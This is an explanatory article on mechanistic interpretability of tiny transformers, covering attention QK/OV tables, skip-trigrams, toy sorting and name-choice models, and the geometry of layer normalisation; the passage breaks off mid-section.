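# Small toy transformers as models for studying attention and embedding geometry

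## What a transformer computes and what a toy version leaves out

A transformer is a neural network that makes predictions from a sequence of symbols, most often about which symbol comes next. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation, and most large language models are now based on it. The symbols, called tokens, are words, parts of words or, in small experiments, single digits and letters. The network converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, then combines and transforms these vectors. In a large model each vector has thousands of coordinates, so nobody can visualize one directly.

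Some researchers therefore train toy transformers, cutting the layers, vocabulary, sequence length or dimension so that they can inspect the internals completely. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what a network computes from its weights and internal vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) supplied much of the field's terminology in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They started with the simplest models they could build, hoping to find patterns that would carry over to larger ones. Later toy models are much smaller than theirs. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) trained one whose vectors have only two coordinates. Its forward pass (the steps from input to prediction) is short enough to write out in full.

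### One forward pass

The model has a vocabulary size N of 12 tokens, the integers 0 to 10 and a plus sign. Its sequence length S, the number of positions it reads at once, is 8, and its embedding dimension d is 2. It stores one learned vector for each token (the token embedding) and one for each position (the position embedding). At position i it adds the two:

e_i = x_i + p_i

This sum is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every later component adds its output. Without the position term, the model could not identify which of several earlier tokens came last.

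Next comes the attention head, the component that moves information between positions. Three learned matrices turn each embedding into a query, a key and a value:

q_i = W_Q e_i,  k_i = W_K e_i,  v_i = W_V e_i

The query belongs to the position that receives information, and the key and value belong to a position that supplies it. The score for a pair is the dot product of query i and key j, divided by the square root of the head dimension d_h. Serret (2026) explains in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* that if the coordinates of both vectors are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance d_h, so dividing by the square root of d_h brings the variance back to 1.

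A causal mask then sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. During training the model predicts the next token at all positions in parallel, and without the mask each position could simply copy the answer from its neighbour. The softmax function exponentiates the remaining scores and divides each by their total, which yields positive weights α_ij that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The head adds up the values in those proportions, and the result joins the residual stream:

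z_i = e_i + Σ_j α_ij v_j

Next, an MLP, or feed-forward network, maps the two coordinates of z_i to 32 hidden numbers, replaces the negative ones with zero, and maps the result back to two coordinates, which the model again adds to the stream: h_i = z_i + MLP(z_i). The MLP works on each position separately. Finally, the unembedding, a linear map with a bias, converts h_i into 12 scores called logits, and a second softmax turns the logits into next-token probabilities.

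The toy model leaves out two parts of the usual design, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in full. Ordinarily, each head multiplies its weighted sum by a fourth matrix, W_O, which brings it from d_h back to d dimensions. Here d_h and d are both 2, so the sum can be added directly to the residual stream. The toy model also omits the normalisation that modern transformers apply to the vector before each block.

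### A worked example in two dimensions

One can also choose the weights by hand, as the web tutorial *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* does for a model that continues the string "aabaab". That model uses eight dimensions: five for position, two for token identity and one as scratch space. Two dimensions are enough for a smaller task with two tokens, a and b, and two positions, 0 and 1, where the model at position 1 must predict the token at position 0.

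Let the horizontal coordinate represent token identity, with a at (1, 0) and b at (−1, 0). Let the vertical coordinate represent position, with position 0 at (0, 1) and position 1 at (0, −1). Adding the token and position vectors for the input "a b" gives e_0 = (1, 1) and e_1 = (−1, −1).

In this example, W_Q makes the query (−2 × vertical, 0), W_K makes the key (vertical, 0), and W_V makes the value (2 × horizontal, 0). At position 1 the query is (2, 0). The keys are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the dot products are 2 and −2, or 1.414 and −1.414 after division by √2. Their exponentials are 4.113 and 0.243, so the attention weights are 0.9442 for position 0 and 0.0558 for position 1. The values are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and their weighted sum is (1.777, 0). Adding this to e_1 gives z_1 = (0.777, −1).

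The MLP has two hidden neurons. The first outputs the horizontal coordinate if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the model adds this output to the horizontal coordinate. The second outputs the negated vertical coordinate if that is positive and zero otherwise. Here it outputs 1, which the model adds to the vertical coordinate of −1 to get 0. The final vector is h_1 = (1.554, 0). The logit of a is the horizontal coordinate, and the logit of b is its negative. Softmax of 1.554 and −1.554 gives a probability of 95.7% for a and 4.3% for b, so the model follows the rule.

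Before attention, the point lay on the left, at b's embedding. If the head is deleted, the MLP and unembedding give b a probability of 88%. The head moves the point across the vertical axis, and the MLP then pushes it further from the axis and erases the position coordinate. On the reversed input "b a", the first neuron stays at zero, the final vector is (−0.777, 0), and the model predicts b with a probability of only 82.5%. Without the mask, the same matrices would put 94% of the attention at position 0 on position 1, which holds the token the model has to predict at position 0.

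### Why only two products matter in a head

Queries, keys and values are intermediate results. If one substitutes their definitions, the undivided score becomes e_i^T W_Q^T W_K e_j (the T marks a transpose), and the head's contribution to the stream becomes a weighted sum of the terms W_O W_V e_j. The four matrices therefore enter only as two products:

W_QK = W_Q^T W_K,  W_OV = W_O W_V

The QK matrix determines where a head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it writes to the residual stream as a result. In the worked example, where W_O is the identity matrix, W_QK and W_OV each have a single non-zero entry. The entry in W_QK makes the score −2 times the product of the two vertical coordinates, and the entry in W_OV doubles the horizontal coordinate. The head therefore selects a source by position alone and copies only identity, which is hard to see from W_Q and W_K separately.

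Many different pairs of query and key matrices give the same product. Making every key ten times longer and every query ten times shorter changes no attention weight, and neither does applying the same rotation to both sets. More generally, replacing W_K by M W_K and W_Q by (M^-1)^T W_Q leaves the head's behaviour unchanged for any invertible matrix M. In a drawing of queries and keys, the shape and orientation of each cloud are therefore partly accidents of training, while the dot products between queries and keys are the same for all these equivalent pairs of matrices.

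Elhage and colleagues point out a similar freedom in the residual stream. Rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so the stream has no privileged basis. The horizontal and vertical axes have a meaning in the example only because the weights were chosen to give them one, and in a trained model of this kind, without normalisation, they would mean nothing in themselves.

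They also justify studying the two matrices separately. If one records the attention patterns of an attention-only transformer (a transformer without MLPs) and runs it again with those patterns frozen, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. All the non-linearity comes from computing the attention patterns. Multiplying the two matrices with the embedding and unembedding gives tables over the vocabulary, from which one can read three-token patterns called skip-trigrams.

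The products W_QK and W_OV are d × d matrices, but their rank is at most d_h. In larger models, this restricts each head to a small subspace of the stream. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, for example, d is typically 768 and d_h is 64. When d and d_h are both 2, the restriction disappears and a head can use the whole plane.

### How the unembedding divides the plane

The last step has a simple geometry. Each token t has an unembedding vector w_t and a bias b_t, and its logit is w_t · h + b_t. Token t outscores token u wherever

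(w_t − w_u) · h + (b_t − b_u) > 0

which is one side of a straight line perpendicular to w_t − w_u. The set of vectors for which t outscores every other token is the overlap of such half-planes. This set is the token's decision region. It is always convex, with straight edges, and it may be empty.

The worked example has two regions, the right half of the plane for a and the left half for b. If we add a third token c with unembedding vector (0, 0) and zero bias, its logit is 0 everywhere and the model never predicts it. With a bias of 1, c has the highest logit in the vertical strip between −1 and 1. The input "a b" still ends up in a's region, at 1.554, but "b a" ends up inside the strip, at −0.777, so the model now wrongly predicts c, although nothing before the unembedding has changed.

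We can therefore describe the whole forward pass as transport, in which the model answers correctly if the final vector h lands in the right region. Mahajne and Moldwin interpret their trained model this way. But the regions show only which token has the highest logit. The model's confidence depends on how far h is from the boundary, because the difference between two logits grows in proportion to that distance. The boundaries are also straight only in the space of h. In the space of vectors before the MLP, they can bend wherever a hidden neuron switches on or off.

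### What there is to reduce

A researcher can simplify a transformer by reducing the number of layers, the number of heads H, their dimension d_h, the vocabulary size N, the sequence length S or the embedding dimension d, or by removing the MLP or the normalisation. Toy models differ in which of these simplifications they make. The table compares two toy models with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model that DeepSeek-AI (2026) describes in *DeepSeek-V4*.

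| | Mahajne and Moldwin | Elhage and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 | 0 to 2 | 61 |
| Heads per layer (H) | 1 | typically 12 | 128 |
| Head dimension (d_h) | 2 | typically 64 | 512 |
| Embedding dimension (d) | 2 | typically 768 | 7,168 |
| Vocabulary (N) | 12 | about 50,000 | about 128,000 |
| Sequence length (S) | 8 | 2,048 | 1 million |
| Feed-forward part | 32 hidden units | none | 7 active expert networks of 3,072 units each |
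| Normalisation | none | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |

The two-dimensional model has about 250 parameters in total, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* (2026) lists 2.8 trillion parameters, with 93 layers, 96 heads and the same embedding dimension of 7,168. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calls Kimi K3 the largest open-weight release when it launched in July.

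Elhage and colleagues regard dropping the MLPs as a very substantive change, and leaving biases and layer normalisation out of their equations as more superficial. A bias, for example, can be folded into the weights if one coordinate of the residual stream always equals 1. Their view is reasonable when d is 768, but when d is 2 the same trick uses up half of the space, and layer normalisation, which removes very little in a wide model, leaves hardly anything to draw. How much a simplification matters therefore depends on how much the model's other quantities have been reduced.

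Large models also differ in architecture from the forward pass above. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers use a form of linear attention, which carries a fixed-size state along the sequence instead of comparing each query with every earlier key. Layers can also read the residual streams of earlier layers through an additional attention step. DeepSeek-V4 compresses its keys and values, makes the residual stream four times as wide, and replaces plain addition with learned mixing between the strands. The QK and OV matrices of a one-layer toy model must be adapted before they apply to such layers.

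### Projecting onto two dimensions versus having only two

Another way to get a flat picture is to project a large model's vectors onto a plane. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the points vary most, while t-SNE and UMAP distort the space to keep near neighbours close together. All three discard information. Infinitely many vectors with 7,168 coordinates land on the same point of the plane, so two points that coincide in the picture may lie far apart in the model. Decision boundaries are generally lost too, because projecting a high-dimensional boundary usually covers the whole plane.

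Projecting embeddings onto fewer dimensions can be misleading, even when going from two dimensions to one in the hand-built model. On the vertical axis, the point at position 1 sits at −1 both before and after attention, so the projection hides the one step that decides the answer. PCA could well choose that axis, because it picks the directions of greatest variance, which are not necessarily the ones the model uses. If the position embeddings were ten times longer and W_QK a hundred times smaller, the embeddings would vary most in the vertical direction, but every prediction would stay the same. Projection can still be informative. Elhage and colleagues found that the token embeddings of wide models concentrate in a relatively small fraction of the available dimensions, although a small fraction of several thousand dimensions is still far more than two.

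The embeddings of a model trained with d = 2 can be plotted without discarding any directions. With 12 tokens and 8 positions, there are 96 possible combined embeddings, and all of them fit in one scatter plot, as do their queries, keys and values. The MLP's 32 hidden activations and the 12 logits don't fit in a plot of this kind, but each is a function of a point in the plane and can be drawn as a map over it.

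The eight-dimensional tutorial model gives every token and every position its own axis, but a model with twelve tokens, eight positions and two dimensions must place them all in the same plane, where they can interfere with one another. The arrangement that training finds may therefore be a solution to crowding that a wider model would never need.

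## One-layer attention-only models read from their weight matrices

The residual stream of a one-layer attention-only model is far too wide to plot, but a reader can still interpret the model by looking up individual entries in the vocabulary-sized tables of Elhage and colleagues.

### From zero layers to one

The derivation starts with a model that has no layers at all, which embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it. Let t_i be a vector with a 1 in the entry for the token at position i and 0 everywhere else. Let the columns of W_E be the token embeddings, and let W_U be the unembedding matrix. The logits are then

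logits_i = W_U W_E t_i

This model has no access to earlier tokens, so it can at best learn bigram statistics, which are how often each token follows any given token. Training pushes W_U W_E towards a table of the logarithms of these frequencies. The unembedding is not the inverse of the embedding, because then the model would always predict a repeat of the current token.

An attention layer adds the output of each head to the residual stream. Since the unembedding is linear, it can act on each term of the sum separately:

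logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j α^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because each term follows one path from an input token to the logits. The first term, the direct path, is the zero-layer model again. It still contributes only bigram statistics, and mostly those that the heads do not already cover, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head adds one further term, and the attention weights α^h_ij in it come from the scores

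s^h_ij = t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK^h W_E) t_j

The QK and OV tables each have N rows and N columns. The QK entry for "in" and "keep" is the score with which the current token "in" attends to an earlier "keep", and these scores are divided by √d_h before the softmax. The OV entry for "keep" and "mind" is the amount that full attention to "keep" would add to the logit of "mind".

With about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. These entries are far from independent, because each table is the product of a 50,000 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 50,000 matrix, which together contain 6.4 million numbers. Tokens with similar embeddings necessarily get similar entries.

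These models add position vectors only to the inputs of the query and key matrices, not to the residual stream. The OV table is therefore complete, but the QK table lacks the positional part of the attention score. A few heads are mainly positional, including one that attends to the current or previous token regardless of which token it is.

Deeper models can also behave like one-layer models during training. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes two-layer attention-only models that behave first like a zero-layer transformer and then like a one-layer transformer, before starting to diverge from both.

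### Skip-trigrams

A skip-trigram is a three-token rule that combines a large QK table entry for a current token and a source token with a large OV table entry for the same source token and a predicted token. If the source token occurred anywhere earlier and the current token attends to it, the head raises the logit of the predicted token. Elhage and colleagues, who use the term, write the rule as "source … current predicted", where the dots stand for any number of tokens.

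Most of the reported skip-trigrams copy the source token. The blog post *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* explains one row of the examples. If "perfect" appears earlier in the text, the tokens "are", "looks", "is" and "provides" attend back to it, and the head raises the logit of "perfect" most, followed by those of "super", "absolute" and "pure". The head therefore repeats a word only where that kind of word would fit.

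Other entries reflect how the tokeniser splits words. " Ralph" with a space in front is a single token, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph". Another skip-trigram, "Israel … K nes", comes from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, whose name the tokeniser splits after the first letter.

Skip-trigrams can also be read from the weights of some models that keep their MLP. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) studies single-layer models with a bilinear MLP, which multiplies two linear functions of its input and has no other non-linearity. The MLP's effect on a pair of tokens can also be read from a matrix. In one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights for predicting a quotation mark belonged to a verb such as "say", "shout" or "whisper" followed by a comma or colon.

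### Errors that follow from separate tables

The QK table links the source token to the current token, and the OV table links the source token to the predicted token, but neither table links all three. For a fixed source token, the effect on the logits is the product of an attention weight, which depends on the current token, and an OV entry, which depends on the predicted token.

In an example from Elhage and colleagues, a head that learns "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Suppose "in" gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.8 and "at" gives it 0.4, and the OV entries of "keep" are 5 for "mind" and 3 for "bay". The head then adds 4 to the logit of "mind" and 2.4 to that of "bay" after "in", and 2 and 1.2 after "at", so it favours "mind" in both cases. No choice of positive numbers avoids this, because the ratio between the two boosts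 is the same after every current token.

The complete model can still get both phrases right. The direct path can favour "bay" after "at", and a second head can handle one of the phrases. Elhage and colleagues think the model probably does better overall with this error than without it. They found many such errors in the expanded tables but did not measure how much they reduce accuracy. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) instead proposes changing the architecture so that attention scores depend on three tokens at once, which would let a model treat "keep", "in" and "mind" as one combination.

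### Counting the copying heads

The OV table M has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a single number, based on M's eigenvalues, that would identify copying heads. An eigenvector v of M satisfies M v = λ v, where v is a weighted combination of tokens. If λ is a positive real number, attention to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. A copying table should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a table with random entries has about as many positive as negative ones, and many complex ones. The calculation takes little compute because the non-zero eigenvalues of a product AB are the same as those of BA, so they can be found from a 64 × 64 matrix instead of a 50,000 × 50,000 one.

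By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model copied to a significant degree. The largest table entries gave the same impression.

However, the eigenvalues measure copying only on average. Their sum equals the sum of the table's diagonal entries, which give each token's effect on its own logit, but individual entries can have the opposite sign from the sum. For example, a two-token table with rows (−1, 3) and (−2, 4) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, although the first token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and treat the eigenvalues as strong but not conclusive evidence of copying.

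### What the tables leave out

Elhage and colleagues left out MLPs partly because attention heads posed problems that earlier work on vision models had not addressed, and these are easier to study in isolation. They also had much less success understanding MLPs. They call this a major weakness of the work, since MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An MLP's non-linearity also prevents the path expansion from passing through it.

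The equations omit biases on the grounds that, in an attention-only model, they mostly add a fixed amount to the logits. The equations also omit layer normalisation, although the trained models used it. In a one-layer model the heads' only inputs are embeddings, so one can normalise every embedding in advance and compute the tables from the results. The normalisation before the unembedding remains, but once its fixed parts are folded into the weights, it only multiplies all contributions at a position by a common factor.

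The softmax is a more serious complication. The attention paid to "keep" depends on every other token in the prompt, as Elhage and colleagues note in passing. Suppose the prompt also contains a token whose score is 10 higher than that of "keep" and whose OV entries are all zero. That token takes more than 99.99% of the attention the two share, so the head writes almost nothing and the skip-trigram has almost no effect. This competition lets a one-layer model respond to combinations of many tokens, which a plain sum of skip-trigrams cannot do. Whether this matters in practice depends on which tokens occur together in real text, which can't be determined from the weights alone. The softmax also makes entries in different rows of the QK table incomparable, because adding a constant to a whole row doesn't change any attention weight.

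Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression. They see no remaining "algorithmic mystery", but nobody could hold the whole model in their head. The softmax makes this comparison somewhat too generous. It fits the OV tables, whose effect is linear once the attention weights are fixed, better than the QK tables.

Researchers still use these tables for larger models. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), for example, builds on the same OV table to work out what a head does. But one table per head is informative only if each head is a meaningful unit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple parts, allowing each part to span multiple heads. In the attention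 layers, the parts typically spanned several heads.

### Sorting short lists with one head

A person can read the complete tables of a model with a dozen tokens and a single head. Qi and Zhong trained such models to sort lists of small integers during a four-day project in January 2023. Each model had one layer, one head, 56 dimensions and about 15,000 parameters, with no MLP or normalisation.

They compared causal (masked) attention with bidirectional attention, where each position reads the whole input. The causal models received the unsorted list and a separator, then produced the sorted list one number at a time, with the earlier numbers as input. The bidirectional model received only the unsorted list and produced all the sorted numbers at once, one at each position.

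| Attention | Lists | Repeated numbers | Final loss | Lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10 numbers from 0 to 9 | yes | 0.015 | 98.6% of random lists, 96.8% of hard ones |
| Causal | 10 numbers from 0 to 14 | no | 0.0006 | all |
| Bidirectional | 1 to 10 numbers from 0 to 9 | yes | 0.0003 | all but two of a million |

The hard lists repeated a few numbers many times. The bidirectional model had a harder task than the first causal model, because its lists varied in length and it had no access to the numbers already produced, but it still did better.

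On lists without repeated numbers, the causal model uses a simple method that is visible in its tables. In the QK table, each number attends only to larger numbers, and generally more to those closer in value. In the OV table, the largest entries lie on the diagonal, so each number raises its own logit most. If the list is 7, 2, 5 and the model has just produced 2, the head attends more to 5 than to 7, and copies 5.

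The QK table has one irregularity. A number attends more to itself than to the number six above it, even though the higher number could be the right answer. Only nine of the 3,003 possible sorted lists contain a gap of six. The model still sorts them correctly, most likely because it saw all of them in training. However, its loss was highest on one of these lists, a permutation of 0 and 6 to 14.

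This method fails when numbers repeat, because the next number may equal the current one. The bidirectional model uses a different algorithm, which calculates the number at any place in the sorted list directly. For a list a_0, …, a_{n−1} and a place k, counted from zero, define

f_k(x) = Σ_i min(0, a_i − x) + (k + 0.5) x

The function f_k is largest when x equals the number at place k. Its slope at x is k + 0.5 minus the number of list elements below x, because each such element reduces the slope by 1. The slope is positive while at most k elements lie below x and negative once k + 1 do, so the peak is at the element with place k. This also works when the list contains repeated elements. For the list 2, 5, 5 and k = 1, the function equals 3 at x = 2, 4 at x = 4, 4.5 at x = 5 and 3 at x = 6, so the answer is 5.

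A single head can calculate this sum because attention adds up contributions. Qi and Zhong found that the OV contribution of each number is roughly a piecewise linear function of the output digit that peaks at the number itself. This function matches min(0, a_i − x) up to scaling, a constant and a multiple of x. The head attends almost equally to the numbers 0 to 8, so their contributions have nearly equal weight. The start token supplies the remaining term. Attention to it raises the logits of larger digits, and the ratio of this attention to the attention on a list number grows almost linearly with the place k.

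The fit has two exceptions. The number 9 gets less attention than the others, which does no harm because min(0, 9 − x) is zero for every digit. At the first position in the list, the model attends more to small numbers and seems to pick out the minimum directly.

Qi and Zhong think the causal model did worse on lists with repetitions because it mixed the two methods. In its final QK table, the numbers 0 to 4 attend almost evenly to one another, as the second method requires, while the numbers 5 to 9 still attend mainly to larger numbers, as in the first. The tendency to attend to larger numbers appeared early in training, and the model later moved only part of the way towards even attention. Its errors occurred where the output changes from one number to the next. For a list of six 8s and four 9s, for instance, it produced seven 8s and three 9s.

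Qi and Zhong are not certain of this explanation, but one experiment supports it well. They gave the causal model the same query vector whatever number it had just produced, which blocked the first method. The loss fell to about 0.0003 and the accuracy rose to 100%. The causal model could therefore represent a good solution, but training had led it to a worse one because a simpler partial solution was available.

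The training data can also change what a head does. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained one-layer models with two heads, 96 dimensions and layer normalisation to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. When the average gap between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists was 4.7, the heads divided the number range between them, and each copied the numbers in its own part. With an average gap of 2.2 and less variation, one head copied all numbers and the other had a negative OV diagonal, so it slightly suppressed every number it attended to. Replacing the suppressing head's output with its average left the accuracy unchanged and raised the loss slightly, so its negative diagonal matters less for the result than it appears to in the table.

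### Two heads for choosing a name

In indirect object identification, a model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. Earlier work on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, had traced this ability to several classes of heads that work in sequence. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) asked how small a model trained only for this task could be.

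The symbolic version has no words except names. Each input consists of a start marker, two different names, a repetition of one of them, and an end marker. At the end marker, the model must predict the name that was not repeated. With six names, there are 60 possible inputs. The models have 8 tokens and 8 dimensions, with no MLPs or normalisation. The head dimension is 8 divided by the number of heads, so adding a head does not add parameters.

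A zero-layer model gave each of the six names a probability of about 17%. A one-layer model with one head narrowed the choice to the two names in the prompt, but gave each about 50%. A one-layer model with two heads reached 100% accuracy.

One head is not enough, at least if it treats all names alike. Let w_1, w_2 and w_3 be the attention weights from the end marker to the three names. If the head copies, each name's logit grows with the total attention on its occurrences. For the input "A B B", A must have a higher logit than B, which requires w_1 > w_2 + w_3. For "A B A", B must have a higher logit than A, which requires w_2 > w_1 + w_3. Adding the two conditions gives 0 > 2w_3, which is impossible because attention weights are never negative. If the head instead lowers the logit of each name it attends to, the repeated name can fall below the unrepeated one, but both fall below the four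 names not in the prompt.

A second head solves this problem because its OV table can have the opposite sign. Suppose the first head divides its attention equally between the first two names and adds 5 to the logit of each. The second head attends only to the third name and subtracts 10 from its logit. The unrepeated name then has a logit of 5, the repeated name −5 and the others 0, which gives the right answer a probability of 97%.

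Adhikari describes a similar division between the two heads of the trained model, with one additive and the other contrastive. The main evidence comes from splitting the residual stream at the end marker into the two heads' outputs. The first head's output aligned most closely with the sum of the two name vectors, and the second's with the correct name vector minus the incorrect one. When the model adds these outputs, the incorrect name roughly cancels. The separation is not clean, since the second head's output also has a component along the sum.

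The OV eigenvalues are consistent with this interpretation. The first head's eigenvalues fit the profile of a copying head, while half of the second head's are positive and the other half are complex with negative real parts. Adhikari also reports a large negative eigenvalue, about −17.5, in the second head's QK table and interprets it as suppression. This is weaker evidence because most of that table covers queries from the names, and only the query from the end marker affects the answer in a one-layer model.

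In another test, Adhikari replaced all name embeddings with their average. The first head still attended to the first two names, so it relies on position. The second head attended mainly to the third name. With the real names, its average attention also favoured whichever of the first two names was not repeated, and Adhikari concludes that it combines position with context. But it cannot do this by comparing names, because the ratio between the end marker's attention to the first name and its attention to the second depends only on those two names' scores, and neither score involves the third name.

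An average over many inputs can still create that impression if some names attract more attention than others. Suppose A always attracts far more attention than B. In "A B B" the unrepeated A gets nearly all the attention, while in "B A A" the two copies of A share it. Averaged over these two inputs, the unrepeated name gets about half of the attention and each copy of the repeated name gets about a quarter.

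When retrained without position embeddings, the two-head model reached only about 70% accuracy, and its heads no longer took on different roles. The original model therefore relies heavily on position, which is easy in this task because the third name is always the one to exclude. The hand-made solution above adds up a contribution from each name at its position, so it amounts to skip-trigrams with positions attached, although Adhikari presents this kind of exclusion as beyond the capacity of skip-trigrams. Every training batch contained all 60 inputs, so the perfect score includes no unseen cases.

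Adhikari suggests that the circuit in GPT-2 small may be more complex than necessary because that model has to learn many tasks at once. The toy result fits this suggestion, but it also fits a simpler explanation, which is that the symbolic task never requires a model to detect repetition. In ordinary sentences a model has to do so because the repeated name has no fixed position.

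## How layer normalisation and its placement shape what can be drawn

Nearly all large language models use normalisation, but Qi and Zhong's sorting models and Adhikari's name-choosing models do not. In a model with only two or three dimensions, whether and where normalisation is applied determines much of what a drawing can show.

### From a vector to a point on a sphere

Let y be a vector with d coordinates, μ the mean of those coordinates and σ their standard deviation. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) calculates

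LN(y) = (y − μ**1**) / σ

where **1** is the vector (1, …, 1). Usually the model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias.

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) splits the formula into a projection and a scaling. The coordinates of y − μ**1** sum to zero, so that vector is orthogonal to **1**, and the part subtracted, μ**1**, is parallel to **1**. Subtracting the mean therefore projects y orthogonally onto the hyperplane perpendicular to **1** (a plane when d = 3). The squared length of the projected vector is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, dσ², so its length is √d · σ, and dividing by σ makes it √d.

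Every output therefore lies on a sphere of radius √d inside a (d − 1)-dimensional hyperplane. The sphere's surface has one dimension fewer than the hyperplane, so its dimension is d − 2. Molina (2023), in *Traveling Words*, calls the sphere (d − 1)-dimensional, but that is the dimension of the hyperplane.

The vector y = (2, 1, 0) has mean 1, and subtracting it gives (1, 0, −1). The standard deviation is √(2/3), or 0.816, so LayerNorm outputs (1.225, 0, −1.225), which has length √3. To draw this point in the plane orthogonal to (1, 1, 1), we can use the perpendicular axes (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (1, 1, −2)/√6. On these axes the output has coordinates (0.866, 1.5), which puts it at 60° on a circle of radius √3. The vector (5, 3, 1) maps to the same point because it equals 2 × (2, 1, 0) + (1, 1, 1), and LayerNorm removes both the factor and the shift, leaving only the angle.

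With d = 2, layer normalisation preserves only which coordinate is larger. If the first is larger, the output is (1, −1), and if the second is larger, the output is (−1, 1). If they are equal, σ is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, points out that such a vector then goes to zero. The constant also creates a narrow transition between the two outputs. At its default value of 0.00001, coordinates that differ by 0.1 give an output within 0.2% of one of the two points. A small change in the weights can therefore flip an output from one point to the other, and these jumps can cause loss spikes during training.

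Putting LayerNorm before the attention head would damage the hand-built model with tokens a and b. For the input "a b", the combined embeddings are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). LayerNorm would turn both into (0, 0), so the head would add nothing and the model would wrongly predict b with 88% probability, as it does when the head is deleted. For "b a", the embeddings are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), which LayerNorm leaves unchanged.

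LayerNorm therefore has a continuous range of outputs only when d is at least 3, and at d = 3 the outputs form a circle. RMS normalisation (RMSNorm) divides by the root mean square of the coordinates without the projection, so its outputs already form a circle at d = 2, with radius √2. All four embeddings in the hand-built model lie on that circle, so RMSNorm would not move them.

In wide models, LayerNorm and RMSNorm differ little. For *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models with between 1,600 and 4,096 dimensions. On average, the hidden vectors had no component along **1**, even in the two models that use RMSNorm. They conclude that subtracting the mean is redundant once a model has been trained. This is plausible, but the models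 need not have learned to remove that component, because a random vector with 4,096 coordinates also lies within about one degree of a right angle to any fixed direction. In three dimensions, by contrast, the component along **1** accounts on average for a third of a random vector's squared length.

### Folding gains and biases into the weights

Riechers shows that the gain stretches the sphere along the coordinate axes into an ellipsoid and tilts the plane, and that the bias shifts the result. With a gain of (2, 1, 1), the point (1.225, 0, −1.225) moves to (2.449, 0, −1.225). The circle becomes an ellipse in the plane orthogonal to (½, 1, 1), and one angle still specifies each point on it.

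We can undo this distortion without changing the model. If the next operation is a linear map with matrix W and bias c, then for a normalised vector n, a gain g and a bias b,

W(g ⊙ n + b) + c = (W diag(g)) n + (Wb + c)

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and diag(g) is the matrix with g on its diagonal. We can therefore scale the columns of W by the gain, add Wb to c, and draw n on its plain circle. In an attention head, the QK matrix becomes diag(g) W_QK diag(g), and the normalisation's bias becomes biases on the queries, keys and values. A table of attention scores that leaves out the gain is wrong, even though the gain no longer appears in the drawing.

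The projection is linear too, so W can absorb it in the same way. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) describes how to move it into the preceding layer instead. If LayerNorm directly follows a linear layer, centring that layer's weights ensures that its outputs always have mean zero, so RMSNorm gives exactly the same result. A three-dimensional token embedding followed by LayerNorm is thus equivalent, apart from a constant factor, to a two-dimensional one followed by RMSNorm. The division by σ is the only part that no matrix can absorb, because σ differs between vectors.

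### Where to put the normalisation

The standard placement today, pre-norm, applies the normalisation to the input of each block. With x_i for the token embedding and p_i for the position embedding, a one-layer attention-only model with one head computes

z_i = x_i + p_i + Σ_j α_ij W_OV LN(x_j + p_j)

and it also calculates the attention weights α_ij from the normalised sums. The first two terms bypass the normalisation. At d = 3, the head's inputs lie on a circle, but the residual path carries x_i + p_i with all three coordinates.

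The circle alone therefore doesn't determine the prediction. Suppose the sum at the last position is either (2, 1, 0) or (5, 3, 1), with everything else the same. Both have the same angle, so the head adds the same vector to both, say (−1.5, 0, 0), giving (0.5, 1, 0) and (3.5, 3, 1). If the three coordinates are the logits of three tokens, the model predicts the second token in the first case and the first token in the second. Another LayerNorm before the unembedding would not change either prediction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by a positive number keep the coordinates in the same order.

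The blog post *Visualizing small Attention-only Transformers* avoids the problem by moving LayerNorm to directly after the token embedding:

e_i = LN(x_i) + p_i,  z_i = e_i + Σ_j α_ij W_OV e_j

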